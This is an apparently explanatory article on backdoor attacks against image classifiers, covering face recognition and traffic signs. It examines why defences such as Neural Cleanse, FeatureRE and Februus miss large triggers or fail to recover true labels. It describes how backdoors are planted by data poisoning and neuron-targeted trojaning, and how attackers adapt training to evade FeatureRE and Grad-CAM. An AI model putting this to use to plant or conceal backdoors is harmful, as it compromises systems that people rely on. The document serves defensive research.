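# Large backdoor triggers: why defences that detect them may still fail to recover the true label

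## What is a large trigger, and what must a defence do about it?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model so that it assigns a chosen label, the target label, to inputs that contain a certain pattern, the trigger. The model still labels other inputs mostly correctly, so a user who tests it on ordinary data notices nothing wrong. Researchers usually test backdoors on image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Many users download these networks ready-made or pay for online access to them, and nobody can find an attacker's rule by reading millions of numerical weights.

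Early attacks often used small triggers, such as a white square a few pixels wide in the corner of the picture. Many defences assume that the trigger is compact and leaves most of the picture intact (the locality assumption). A large trigger changes a big share of the pixels or stretches across the object to be recognised, which violates this assumption. A defence may still detect that something is wrong with the model or the picture, but have no good way to work out what the picture showed before the attacker altered it.

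### How a backdoor gets into a face-recognition network

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. The attacker stamps the trigger onto some of the training pictures, changes their labels to the target label, and lets training run as normal. The network learns the trigger as if it were a feature of the target class. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training pictures, and the resulting networks gave the target label to about 97% or more of the triggered test pictures.

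*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a harder case, in which the attacker has a trained network but none of its training data. The main example is VGG-Face, a public network that assigns a photograph of a face to one of 2,622 people. The target label is the actor A.J. Buckley.

To build their attack, Liu and colleagues chose a trigger shape, such as a square, and one neuron in the network with strong connections to the layer before it. They then adjusted the pixels inside the shape by gradient descent until that neuron responded strongly. In one run, its value rose from 0 to 107. A randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0 under the same procedure, and the attack built on it worked on 47.4% of the original test pictures, compared with 91.6% for the selected neuron.

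Next, the attacker needs substitutes for the missing training photographs. For each person on the list, Liu and colleagues began with an average face and altered it until the network assigned it to that person with high confidence. The results mostly look nothing like the person, but this doesn't matter for the attack. Finally, they retrained the later layers on two copies of each synthetic face, one with its own label and one with the trigger added and the label "A.J. Buckley".

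The altered network still recognised an ordinary photograph of the actress Abigail Breslin. It identified the same photograph with the trigger stamped on it as A.J. Buckley, and did the same with stamped photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott. Breslin is one of the 2,622 people, so her stamped photograph has a true label that a defence could try to restore. Lopez and Scott are not among them, so the network has no correct label for their photographs. Tests on people outside the 2,622 can therefore measure how often the attack works, but not how often a defence recovers the true label.

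### Coverage, extent, opacity and overlap

Let $x$ be the original picture, $\delta$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask equal to 1 at the pixels the trigger touches and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ the opacity, a number from 0 to 1. The triggered picture $x'$ is then, pixel by pixel,

$$x' = (1-\alpha m)\,x + \alpha m\,\delta .$$

A pixel keeps its value where $m = 0$ and becomes a mixture of the original pixel and the trigger pixel where $m = 1$. For example, at opacity 0.7, a pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95. At opacity 1 it becomes 50, and nothing of the original 200 remains in that pixel.

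"Large" can refer to several things in this formula. One is coverage, the share of pixels where $m = 1$, which depends on the size of both the patch and the picture. On a 32×32 picture, the size used in the common CIFAR-10 test set, a 10×10 patch changes 100 of 1,024 pixels, or 9.8%, and a 16×16 patch changes 256, or 25%. On a 224×224 picture, the size VGG-Face uses, the same 16×16 patch would cover only 0.5%.

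Extent is the area over which the trigger is spread, including gaps. A rough measure is the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses every changed pixel. If an attacker changes every fourth pixel in every fourth row of a 32×32 picture, the trigger has 64 pixels and a coverage of 6.3%, less than that of the 10×10 patch. But its enclosing rectangle takes up 82% of the picture.

A trigger's opacity also matters, separately from its size. In Liu and colleagues' VGG-Face experiments, the attack worked on the network's original test faces 98.8% of the time at opacity 1, 86.8% at 0.7, 59.2% at 0.5 and 36.2% at 0.3. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, likewise found attacks sensitive to transparency and fairly insensitive to size, though that finding is based partly on triggers as small as 3×3 pixels.

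Another quantity is the trigger's overlap with the object, which depends on position as well as size. A 25% patch in the corner of a portrait may miss the face, while a much thinner trigger may cross the eyes. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, count position among the most relevant parameters of an attack, along with size, colour and the share of poisoned training data. Overlap is probably the most important of the four quantities for recovering the true label, but a percentage alone does not show it.

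Papers use different conventions for the opacity and mask symbols, so their values need care to compare. In *TrojanZoo*, $\alpha$ stands for transparency, so $\alpha = 0.2$ means a nearly solid trigger, whereas in papers that use $\alpha$ for opacity it means a faint one. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) also uses $\alpha$ for transparency, and sets the mask to 1 at the pixels the trigger does *not* change. *Neural Cleanse* combines opacity and mask into a single mask with values between 0 and 1, and takes the sum of those values as the trigger's size. By that measure, a trigger covering 7% of the picture at opacity 0.7 has the same size as a solid trigger covering 4.9%.

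The word "large" has no fixed meaning either. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) varies trigger size from 1×1 to 6×6 pixels in one experiment and uses a trigger as big as the whole picture in another. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020) test *ConFoc*, a method for repairing backdoored networks, on a trigger named "Larger", a square whose side is 15% of the picture's, so it covers about 2% of the picture. I would not apply a conclusion about "large triggers" from one of these papers to another without checking how much of the picture the triggers cover.

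### The square and the watermark

Later papers reuse two triggers from the VGG-Face experiments because Liu and colleagues released the networks that contain them. One is a solid block in the bottom right corner, and the other is text and a symbol, like the watermark on a stock photo preview.

The square and the watermark have nearly the same coverage. *Neural Cleanse* gives the original masks as 3,481 pixels for the square and 3,598 for the watermark, which are 6.9% and 7.2% of a 224 × 224 image. Their extents are very different. The square is 59 pixels on a side and fills its own outline, so its extent is also 6.9%, while the watermark, in the words of Liu and colleagues, "spreads across the whole image". Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava point out that the watermark covers features such as the eyes and lips, and they treat this as a violation of one of their working conditions, that a trigger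 should not override the object of interest. The watermark is therefore large by extent and overlap but modest by coverage.

The opacity has to be inferred. The code that Liu and colleagues released defines transparency 0 as a solid trigger and 1 as no trigger, so opacity is one minus transparency. In the paper's comparison of shapes, the square has the same attack success rates and the same accuracy on the original faces as the trigger at 30% transparency, which suggests an opacity of 0.7 for all the shapes. However, accuracy on outsiders' faces differs slightly, at 89.0% in one case and 91.6% in the other. The paper's overview table lists 70% transparency for the face attack, but with a success rate of 95.5%, far above the 36.2% that the paper reports for 70% transparency elsewhere. The 70% in the overview table is most likely the opacity.

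In the same comparison, the watermark was the weakest trigger, working on 59.1% of the original test faces, against 86.8% for the square and 95.5% for a trigger shaped like the Apple logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this to pooling, a step in which the network keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, so a thinly spread pattern is less likely to get through. The explanation is plausible, but the 59.1% figure doesn't show that wide triggers are weak in general. The watermark worked on 100% of faces from outside the original data. For the released watermark network, *Neural Cleanse* reports a success rate of 97.6% and *ConFoc* reports 81.2%, each on a different selection of faces.

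### Sorting triggers by visibility

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort triggers by how they change a picture's pixels. Their method, *BDFirewall*, cleans pictures before they reach the network.

High-visibility triggers replace the pixels in a limited region, so in the formula $\alpha = 1$ and $m$ marks out that region. Examples are the Apple logo and the 3×3 grid used by BadNets, a classic poisoning attack. Semi-visibility triggers lie faintly over the entire picture, so $m = 1$ everywhere and $\alpha$ is low. The best-known example, Blended, mixes a Hello Kitty image into every picture at opacity 0.2, and Li and colleagues use opacities from 0.1 to 0.4 when they make practice triggers of this kind. Low-visibility triggers are almost imperceptible. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the picture. Low-visibility triggers fit the formula only if $\delta$ may change with each picture, and according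 to Li and colleagues, a little random noise often breaks them.

| Trigger | Picture size | Coverage | Extent | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets 3×3 grid | 32×32 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Solid 16×16 patch | 32×32 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| VGG-Face square | 224×224 | 6.9% | 6.9% | probably 0.7 |
| VGG-Face watermark | 224×224 | 7.2% | about the whole picture | probably 0.7 |
| Blended | any | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |

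The scheme is useful, but it does not rank triggers by size. Li and colleagues expect a high-visibility trigger to be local and much smaller than the clean area around it, but a solid patch over half the picture would also belong to that class. The watermark does not fit neatly into either of the first two classes, because it changes its pixels strongly, like a patch, but crosses the whole picture, like an overlay. Visibility and size can also vary independently. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a patch that takes part of its colour from the background beneath it, which makes it harder to see without making it smaller.

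### Four different jobs for a defence

Defending against a backdoor involves several tasks, and a defence can succeed at one and fail at another. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) classifies defences by their inputs and outputs, and the distinctions below mostly follow that classification.

Model detection checks whether a trained network contains a backdoor, sometimes using a few clean pictures. *Neural Cleanse* does this without any triggered pictures. A user can discard a network that fails the check if they have another one to use.

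Input detection checks whether a single picture contains a trigger. If it does, the system can refuse to answer. This stops the attacker from getting the target label, but the person at the camera still goes unrecognised.

Locating the trigger means estimating the mask $m$, which marks the pixels the attacker changed. Wu and colleagues do not list this as a separate task, but many cleaning methods need it as an intermediate step because they paint over those pixels.

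Label recovery means giving the triggered picture its true label. A defence can attempt this by cleaning the picture, as *BDFirewall* does, or by retraining the network, as *ConFoc* does. Recovery demands much more than detection. For VGG-Face, a detector only has to answer yes or no, but a defence that recovers labels has to pick the right person out of 2,622, using whatever the trigger has left of the face.

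### What the numbers measure

Three measures recur in this literature:

- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. It shows what the defence costs ordinary users.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label.
- Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label after the defence.

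Two other rates measure how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models or triggered inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

Papers also use different names for these measures. *ConFoc* calls poisoned accuracy "accuracy with adversarial data". Liu and colleagues report 96.58% "accuracy" on stamped pictures, but they mean attack success, which is nearly the opposite of poisoned accuracy.

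Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava argue that a defence needs all three measures, because a low attack success rate can hide a low poisoned accuracy. The arithmetic is simple. Take triggered pictures whose true label is not the target label. Each one receives its true label, the target label or some third label, so

$$\text{PA} + \text{ASR} + \text{(share given a third label)} = 1 .$$

If a defence brings ASR to zero, the model no longer gives triggered images the attacker's label, but it may give them other wrong labels instead of the true ones. In an extreme case, a defence that painted every suspicious picture solid grey would almost certainly bring ASR to zero on VGG-Face, but the model would recognise practically nobody in those pictures.

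Their own experiments contain a less extreme case, in which they applied the repair step from *Neural Cleanse* to a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor. This step retrains the network on triggered pictures with correct labels. In the best of three runs, ASR fell from 93.81% to 0.00% and clean accuracy was 97.21%, but poisoned accuracy was only 65.35%, a failure that the first two measures don't show. On a test set of 430 pictures, that means the network misread 12 signs without the trigger and 149 with it, and none of those 149 was misread as the target label. With less data for the repair, poisoned accuracy dropped to between 54% and 59%.

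An attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the repaired network gives, but putting a sticker on a sign still causes a wrong answer about a third of the time, which is too often for a car that needs to read stop signs.

The trigger in this experiment was a white square covering about 1% of the picture, in a corner, so hidden content can't have been the main cause of the shortfall. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava blame too little retraining. A large trigger adds a second possible cause, because it may cover the part of the picture that the network needs to classify it, and then even a network with no backdoor would make mistakes. A fair comparison for poisoned accuracy is therefore a clean network's accuracy with the same part of the picture covered, which can be well below its accuracy on uncovered pictures.

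## Why do searches for a small trigger miss models trained on a large one?

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network and some clean, correctly labelled pictures. It starts with an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network gives a chosen label to clean pictures with the pattern added.

Finding such a pattern doesn't prove that the network has a backdoor, because even a clean network will label almost any picture "stop sign" if the pattern covers most of it with a stop sign. *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 method that much later work on trigger inversion builds on, therefore flags a network only if one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others. A large trigger can remove that difference, so the method can miss the backdoor.

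### How the search works

The method takes each label in turn and treats it as a possible target. For a label $t$, it looks for a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, with mask values between 0 and 1, that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,\; f((1-m)\,x+m\,\delta)\big)\;+\;\lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ runs over the clean pictures, and $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the network confidently answers $t$. The second sum, over all pixels $i$, is the mask size, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises it. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures. The result estimates the smallest pattern that makes the network answer $t$ on practically any picture.

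For a traffic-sign network with 43 labels, the search produces 43 patterns and 43 mask sizes. The search is slow for networks with many labels. It took 5.2 hours on a face network with 1,283 labels and can take up to 17 days on the VGG-Face networks. A faster version stops the search for each label early, then completes it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the rest.

The target label of a backdoor should need an unusually small mask, because the attacker's own trigger is already a solution. If $|T|$ is the size of that trigger and $s_i$ the smallest mask size for label $i$, then

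$$s_t \le |T| \ll s_i \quad\text{for every other label } i .$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works reliably, large or small. The second rests on the assumption that the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice.

To decide whether a mask is unusually small, the method computes an anomaly index. It takes the median of all the mask sizes, then the distance of each size from that median, and then the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). The index for label $i$ is

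$$\frac{|s_i-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times \text{MAD}} .$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Medians are useful here because one or two extreme values barely change them, so an infected label's mask size can't distort the baseline enough to prevent detection.

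### An example with ten labels

In an invented example, the search returns a 12-pixel mask for the infected label, which is the attacker's target, and masks of 60 to 140 pixels, in steps of 10, for nine clean labels. The median size is 95 pixels. The infected label is 83 pixels from the median, and the clean labels are between 5 and 45 pixels from it. The median of the ten distances is 25, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 25 = 37.1. The infected label has an index of 83 / 37.1 = 2.24, so the method flags it. The smallest clean mask, at 60 pixels, has an index of 0.94.

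If the attacker uses a larger trigger, so that the smallest pattern that works takes 40 pixels, the median and the MAD stay the same and the index falls to 55 / 37.1 = 1.48. The method misses the backdoor, although the infected label still has the smallest mask of the ten by 20 pixels. In this network, detection fails once the smallest working pattern reaches 21 pixels.

The result also depends on how much the clean labels' masks vary in size. If they ranged from 80 to 120 pixels in steps of 5, the same 40-pixel mask would have an index of 3.1, and the method would catch it. In the first network, even a mask of size zero would only reach 2.56. The test therefore has no fixed trigger size at which it stops working.

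### The sizes at which detection failed

In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments with triggers covering about 1% of the picture, and with the two VGG-Face triggers, every backdoored network had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2. *Neural Cleanse* then tested larger triggers on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs scaled to 32×32 pixels, using white squares from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the picture) up to 16×16 (25%). As the trigger grew, so did the mask that the search found for the target label. Beyond 14×14 pixels (19% of the picture), the masks for the target label were similar in size to those for clean labels, and the index fell below 2.

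The limit was different on other data. The largest trigger the method detected covered 18% of the picture for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten labels, and 39% for YouTube Face, the network with 1,283 people.

The researchers argue that a network with more labels needs larger patterns to make it assign every picture to a clean label, so a larger trigger can still stand out. The YouTube Face result fits this, but three datasets are limited evidence. GTSRB has four times as many labels as MNIST and nearly the same limit, and the three networks also differ in architecture and picture size. I would treat 39% as a result for one face network, not a limit that users can rely on elsewhere.

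A later experiment on MNIST found a much lower limit. Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, ran the same kind of search 50 times for each of six sizes of white square. It succeeded in 94% of runs at 4×4 pixels and in none at 8×8, which is 8% of the picture. Three differences from the 2019 experiments could explain the gap, though Rah and Cho don't test which of them matters. They poisoned 3% of the training data, where the 2019 experiments poisoned at least 10%. They taught the network to turn only 9s into 0s. Their search also compares how hard it is to turn a 9 into each of the other digits, rather than how hard it is to turn any digit into each label.

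Rah and Cho instead propose starting from a misclassified picture that may contain a trigger and measuring how much it must change to receive each of the other labels. They expect the true label to need unusually little change, because the picture still contains most of the original digit. With the same cut-off of 2, this method detected 98% of the pictures with 8×8-pixel triggers and 94% of those with 16×16-pixel triggers, which cover a third of the picture.

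This result is promising, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking a downloaded network, because the defender must already have a triggered picture. The experiment also doesn't include a false-positive rate. A badly written 9 that a clean network misreads as a 4 probably also needs little change to be read as a 9, so the method might flag it as an attack.

### Smaller patterns that also work

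A search for a small trigger can still detect some models trained on a large one, because a much smaller pattern may also activate the backdoor. The attacker's trigger sets only an upper limit on the size of the smallest pattern that works. The following figures from *Neural Cleanse* compare the two sizes.

| Network | Attacker's trigger (pixels) | Mask size found by the search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
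| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig (65 public figures) | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| VGG-Face, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

Even for the wide VGG-Face watermark, the search found a pattern one-sixth its size, covering about 1% of the picture. This was small enough for the method to flag the network and identify the correct target label.

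The researchers attribute the VGG-Face results to the attack's use of chosen neurons, which many other patterns can also activate. This can't fully explain the problem, because the PubFig backdoor came from ordinary data poisoning and the search still found a pattern less than a third the size of the trigger. Picture size may also matter. Neighbouring pixels in a 224×224 picture carry much the same information, so the network can probably recognise a patch from a fraction of it. The GTSRB experiment shows that such a shortcut doesn't always exist, because the patterns there grew until they no longer stood out.

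A small substitute pattern is enough to detect a backdoored model, but defenders can learn little about the real trigger from it. In both VGG-Face networks, the substitute differed from the attacker's trigger in position and appearance. It also had a weaker effect inside the network. The neurons most involved in the watermark backdoor had an average activation of 1.2 on clean pictures, 6.9 with the substitute and 14.0 with the real watermark. A defender who painted over the pixels in the substitute's mask would leave most of the watermark on the face.

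An attacker can also try to remove the shortcut. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describe attacks on object detectors, networks that find and label several objects in one picture. The attacker trains the detector to react only to the exact patch and to ignore similar ones. An inversion method that doesn't reproduce the patch precisely then misses the backdoor. If the patch were also large, there would be no unusually small pattern to find.

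### Better optimisation

Sometimes the search misses a small pattern that exists. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues traced this problem to the product $m\,\delta$ in the formula. The search has to adjust both the mask $m$ and the pattern $\delta$, and the effect of changing one depends on the other. Where the mask is close to zero, changing the pattern barely affects the picture, and where the pattern matches the picture, changing the mask has no effect. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck in a poor solution, typically one with faint changes spread over much of the picture.

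For example, the original search needed to change 725 of 1,024 pixels to make a clean CIFAR-10 network classify aeroplanes as dogs, and the pattern worked on only 66% of the test pictures. Most of the mask values were below 0.1, but removing too many of these faint changes made the pattern fail. The new method found a 39-pixel pattern that worked on 83%.

Tao and colleagues get this result by removing the mask. They give each pixel one variable that brightens it and another that darkens it, and the penalty on each variable follows an S-shaped curve (a tanh function). Because the curve is flat at both ends, the optimiser tends to leave a pixel either unchanged or fully changed, rather than in between.

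A better search helps detection because it can find a much smaller pattern for the target label than a weaker one does. In one backdoored network from the TrojAI competition, the pattern shrank from 381 pixels to 86, and in another from 616 to 351. When the researchers added their optimiser to K-Arm, an existing detector that was nearly 90% accurate on such networks, its accuracy rose by 2 percentage points.

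It is less clear whether the new method helps against large patches, since these experiments vary the kind of attack and not the size of the patch. It should help if the network responds to a small part of the trigger. If the network responds only to the whole patch, there is no smaller pattern to find, and a better optimiser could make detection harder because it also shrinks the masks for clean labels. For instance, the new method got a clean ImageNet network to classify 70% of loggerhead turtle pictures as kangaroos by changing 822 pixels, 1.6% of the picture. The old search changed more than half the picture and achieved this for 28%.

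### Triggers that are not a fixed patch

The search formula can represent a solid white 16×16 square exactly, by setting the mask to 1 inside the square and the pattern to white. So when the method misses this trigger on GTSRB, the cause is the trigger's size.

The formula also covers the Blended trigger. At its opacity of 0.2, the mask is 0.2 at each of the 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 picture, for a total mask size of 205. A solid 14×14 square has a mask size of 196. By this measure, the faint overlay is as large as the biggest square the method could detect on GTSRB, even though a person might not notice it. The search may still find a smaller substitute, but the attacker's trigger no longer guarantees that one exists.

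Other triggers don't fit the mask-and-pattern formula. A photo filter computes each new colour from the old one, and WaNet warps the picture. The change at each pixel depends on what the picture shows, so in general no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. Making the change fainter would not solve this.

However, a network trained on such a trigger may still respond to a fixed pattern. Tao and colleagues tested the WaNet networks that its inventors had released for four datasets. The original search missed all four, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while the improved search caught them all, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. They found that the networks had learned simple features, such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. So part of the failure on WaNet came from the optimiser, not the trigger's shape. Four networks are a small sample, though, and the index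 of 2.25 for CIFAR-10 is close to the cut-off.

A more thorough response is to search for a pattern in the network's internal features instead of in the pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called FeatureRE, which splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns a picture into a list of feature values $a$, and the second part, $B$, turns those values into a label.

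FeatureRE relies on the fact that a trigger works whatever else the picture shows. The features that carry the backdoor should therefore have nearly the same values in every triggered picture, while the other features vary with the content. If $m$ now marks the backdoor features and $t$ holds their typical values, the triggered pictures lie close to the set

$$\{\,a : m\odot a = m\odot t\,\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In geometric terms this is a flat surface in the space of features, which Wang and colleagues call a hyperplane.

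The search trains a second network to alter clean pictures and at the same time looks for the mask $m$. It has three limits:

- The altered pictures must stay close to the originals on average.
- The marked features must vary little from one altered picture to the next.
- The mask may include at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if putting the typical values into the marked features gives the target label for more than 80% of the pictures. It doesn't compare mask sizes between labels, so it can't miss a large trigger because the trigger's mask is similar in size to the clean labels' masks, as the anomaly index does.

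Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of attack. Their comparison left out the original 2019 search but included K-Arm and TABOR, which build on it. On small patches, K-Arm classified every network correctly, and FeatureRE found all 20 backdoors with one false alarm. On photo filters, which change the whole picture, K-Arm found none of the 20 backdoors, TABOR found 5 with 3 false alarms, and FeatureRE found 18 with one false alarm.

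However, FeatureRE limits how much a picture may change. This limit suits a filter or a slight warp better than a large opaque patch, which can alter the picture a great deal. The paper covers seven attacks of different kinds but doesn't test how large a patch FeatureRE can handle.

An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can also train a backdoor to evade it. Wang and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training loss that makes the backdoor features depend on the rest of the picture. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The added term also lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a careful buyer might notice.

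### Locality in recent detectors

In the TrojAI programme, researchers tested many kinds of detectors on networks without knowing in advance which had backdoors. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as networks grew larger. Its failures on large triggers have therefore not discredited the approach as a whole.

Several methods in their report rely on locality even more than the 2019 search did. TopoTrigger favours patterns with few connected pieces, and it clearly outperformed other published methods of its time on two rounds of TrojAI image classifiers. ODSCAN, which checks object detectors, only considers polygon-shaped patches, so it rules out whole-picture triggers. Its developers argue that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily alter an entire scene. This is reasonable for a street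 camera, but it doesn't apply when the attacker can edit the image file. On 594 object detectors, half of them backdoored, ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification.

The locality assumption is useful because without it, a detector has to consider far more patterns, and more of them will work on clean networks by accident. Reese and colleagues describe such "natural" triggers as a major source of false alarms. One remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a pattern merely exploits the normal differences between two classes. If two people differed only in their noses, a pattern that swapped the noses would not be evidence of a backdoor. Adding this check to the 2019 search improved its accuracy by 25%.

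K-Arm considers how fast each label's mask is shrinking as well as its current size, and gives more computing time to labels that make good progress. In one TrojAI network, the target label's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation, and only later became the smallest. A search that stopped early would have dropped the right label. K-Arm helps with triggers that are slow to find, but not with a network whose smallest working pattern is large.

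UNICORN drops the restriction to pixels. It learns to transform the picture into another representation, such as its frequencies, and looks for a mask and a pattern there. In tests on eight attacks, the triggers it found worked on 95.6% of pictures on average. This figure does not measure how often UNICORN tells a backdoored network from a clean one.

The report also contains a theoretical analysis, by a team at Indiana University, of what makes a backdoor detectable. The team measures the distance between the task a backdoored network has learned and the normal task. This distance depends on how rare triggered inputs are in ordinary data, how strongly the attacker's training overrepresents them, and how much the network's answers to them differ from the normal ones. Trigger size is not a separate factor. A larger trigger could make triggered pictures rarer, but even a small checkerboard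 in the corner hardly ever occurs in ordinary photographs. On this account, large triggers are not inherently harder to detect than small ones, and the failure on GTSRB comes from using mask size as the test.

In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that trigger inversion and other classical tools work well against patches that the attacker reuses from picture to picture, but poorly when the trigger changes with each input. They also warn that warps, reflections and other changes to the whole picture are a problem for any defence that looks for a local anomaly. These findings match the results on photo filters, where the form of the trigger causes the failure. They don't explain failures caused by size, such as the 16×16 white square that escaped detection on GTSRB, because the attacker reuses that patch unchanged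 in every picture.

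## What goes wrong when a defence tries to locate a large trigger in an image?

A defence that cleans a picture has to decide which pixels to replace. The pattern that trigger inversion finds is a poor guide, as with the VGG-Face networks. But a triggered picture contains the real trigger, so once one arrives, the defence can test how the network responds to it. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the picture contributed to the prediction. Occlusion methods cover parts of the picture and record how the output changes.

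Both work well on a small patch beside the object. With a large trigger, they may find only enough of it to disable the attack, or they may mark the object as well.

### Februus and its heat map

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, clean every picture before the network classifies it, whether or not it contains a trigger. They locate the trigger with Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method that works on the network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture each feature appears. If $a_i(p)$ is the value of feature $i$ at grid position $p$, and $y_c$ is the network's score for the label $c$ it has chosen, Grad-CAM computes

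$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_i(p)},\qquad H(p)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i \beta_i\,a_i(p)\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid positions. The weight $\beta_i$ measures how much feature $i$ raises the score on average, and the heat map $H$ shows where the features that raise it are. Februus rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, removes every part of the picture above a threshold and puts a neutral colour there.

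A second network then repaints the removed region. Doan and colleagues train it on unlabelled clean images partly covered by grey blocks of random size and position. It learns to reproduce the hidden pixels and to produce images that two other networks classify as real, one using the whole image and the other only the repainted region. Without the repainting, removing the trigger region can reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

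Februus works very well on small triggers. With an 8×8 flower that covers 6.3% of each CIFAR-10 picture, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25%. Poisoned accuracy was 90.08%, about the same as a clean network's accuracy on clean pictures. A 32×32 sticker in the middle of Belgian traffic signs covers only 2% of each 224×224-pixel picture, and poisoned accuracy was 96.98%.

Doan and colleagues also enlarged a sticky-note trigger on German traffic signs from GTSRB. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the picture. When it covered 25%, the attack success rate was still only 1.93%, but accuracy was 80.61%, compared with 96.64% for the standard note. The context suggests that both accuracy figures are for triggered pictures. If so, about 17% of the pictures with the large note received a wrong label that was not the attacker's.

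Doan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of repainting such a large region. That is probably part of the cause, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the note Februus removed. Pieces of the note left on the sign, or pieces of the sign removed with the note, could also lower accuracy.

### The removal threshold

Doan and colleagues choose one threshold for each task: 0.8 for GTSRB, 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and faces, and 0.5 for the Belgian signs. A lower threshold removes more of the picture. They remove as much as they can while accuracy on their own test pictures falls by less than 2%. The threshold therefore depends on how much of an ordinary picture the network can do without, not on the size of the trigger.

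On a clean picture, the hottest region is usually the object itself, so Februus removes part of it. A small trigger draws the heat away from the object, so Februus removes the trigger instead. This probably explains why the GTSRB network was less accurate on clean pictures (95.13%) than on triggered ones (96.64%) after Februus processed them.

A large trigger on top of the object doesn't offer this protection. Suppose, in an invented example, that a patch covers a quarter of a speed-limit sign and part of its number:

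| Part of the picture | Share of the picture | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Most distinctive part of the patch | 10% | 1.0 |
| Rest of the patch | 15% | 0.6 |
| Visible part of the number | 10% | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 65% | 0.2 |

A threshold of 0.8 removes 10% of the picture and leaves more than half of the patch in place. A threshold of 0.5 removes the whole patch, but also what was left of the number, so the repainting network has to infer the speed limit from a red rim. No threshold removes the whole patch and keeps the number, because part of the patch has the same heatmap value as the number.

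The heat map's low resolution adds to the problem. In the GTSRB network, three pooling steps before the last convolutional layer each halve the width and height, so the map has only 4×4 cells, each covering 8×8 pixels. In the face network, it has 14×14 cells of 16×16 pixels. A thin watermark like the one on VGG-Face shares its cells with the skin and eyes between its strokes. If the strokes touched half of the cells, removing those cells would delete half the picture to get rid of a trigger that covers 7% of it.

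Removing a partly transparent watermark also discards information about the face beneath it. At an opacity of 0.7, the original face still contributes 30% of each pixel's value under the watermark, and Februus removes this along with the trigger.

An attacker could also try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM by penalising heat on triggered pictures during training. When Doan and colleagues tested this, a strong penalty made the network less accurate and the backdoor less reliable. The network's average confidence also fell below 20%, which a user would probably notice. A two-piece trigger on faces didn't defeat Februus either, and accuracy on poisoned pictures stayed at 91.42%. Splitting a trigger into pieces is therefore not a problem in itself if each piece is small and leaves the face visible.

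### MISA and attribution for single pixels

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, detect triggered pictures with attribution methods that give each pixel its own value. They define the method with integrated gradients, which compares the picture $x$ with a baseline $b$, such as a black picture. The attribution of pixel $i$ for the predicted label $y$ is

$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F^y\big(b+u(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,du ,$$

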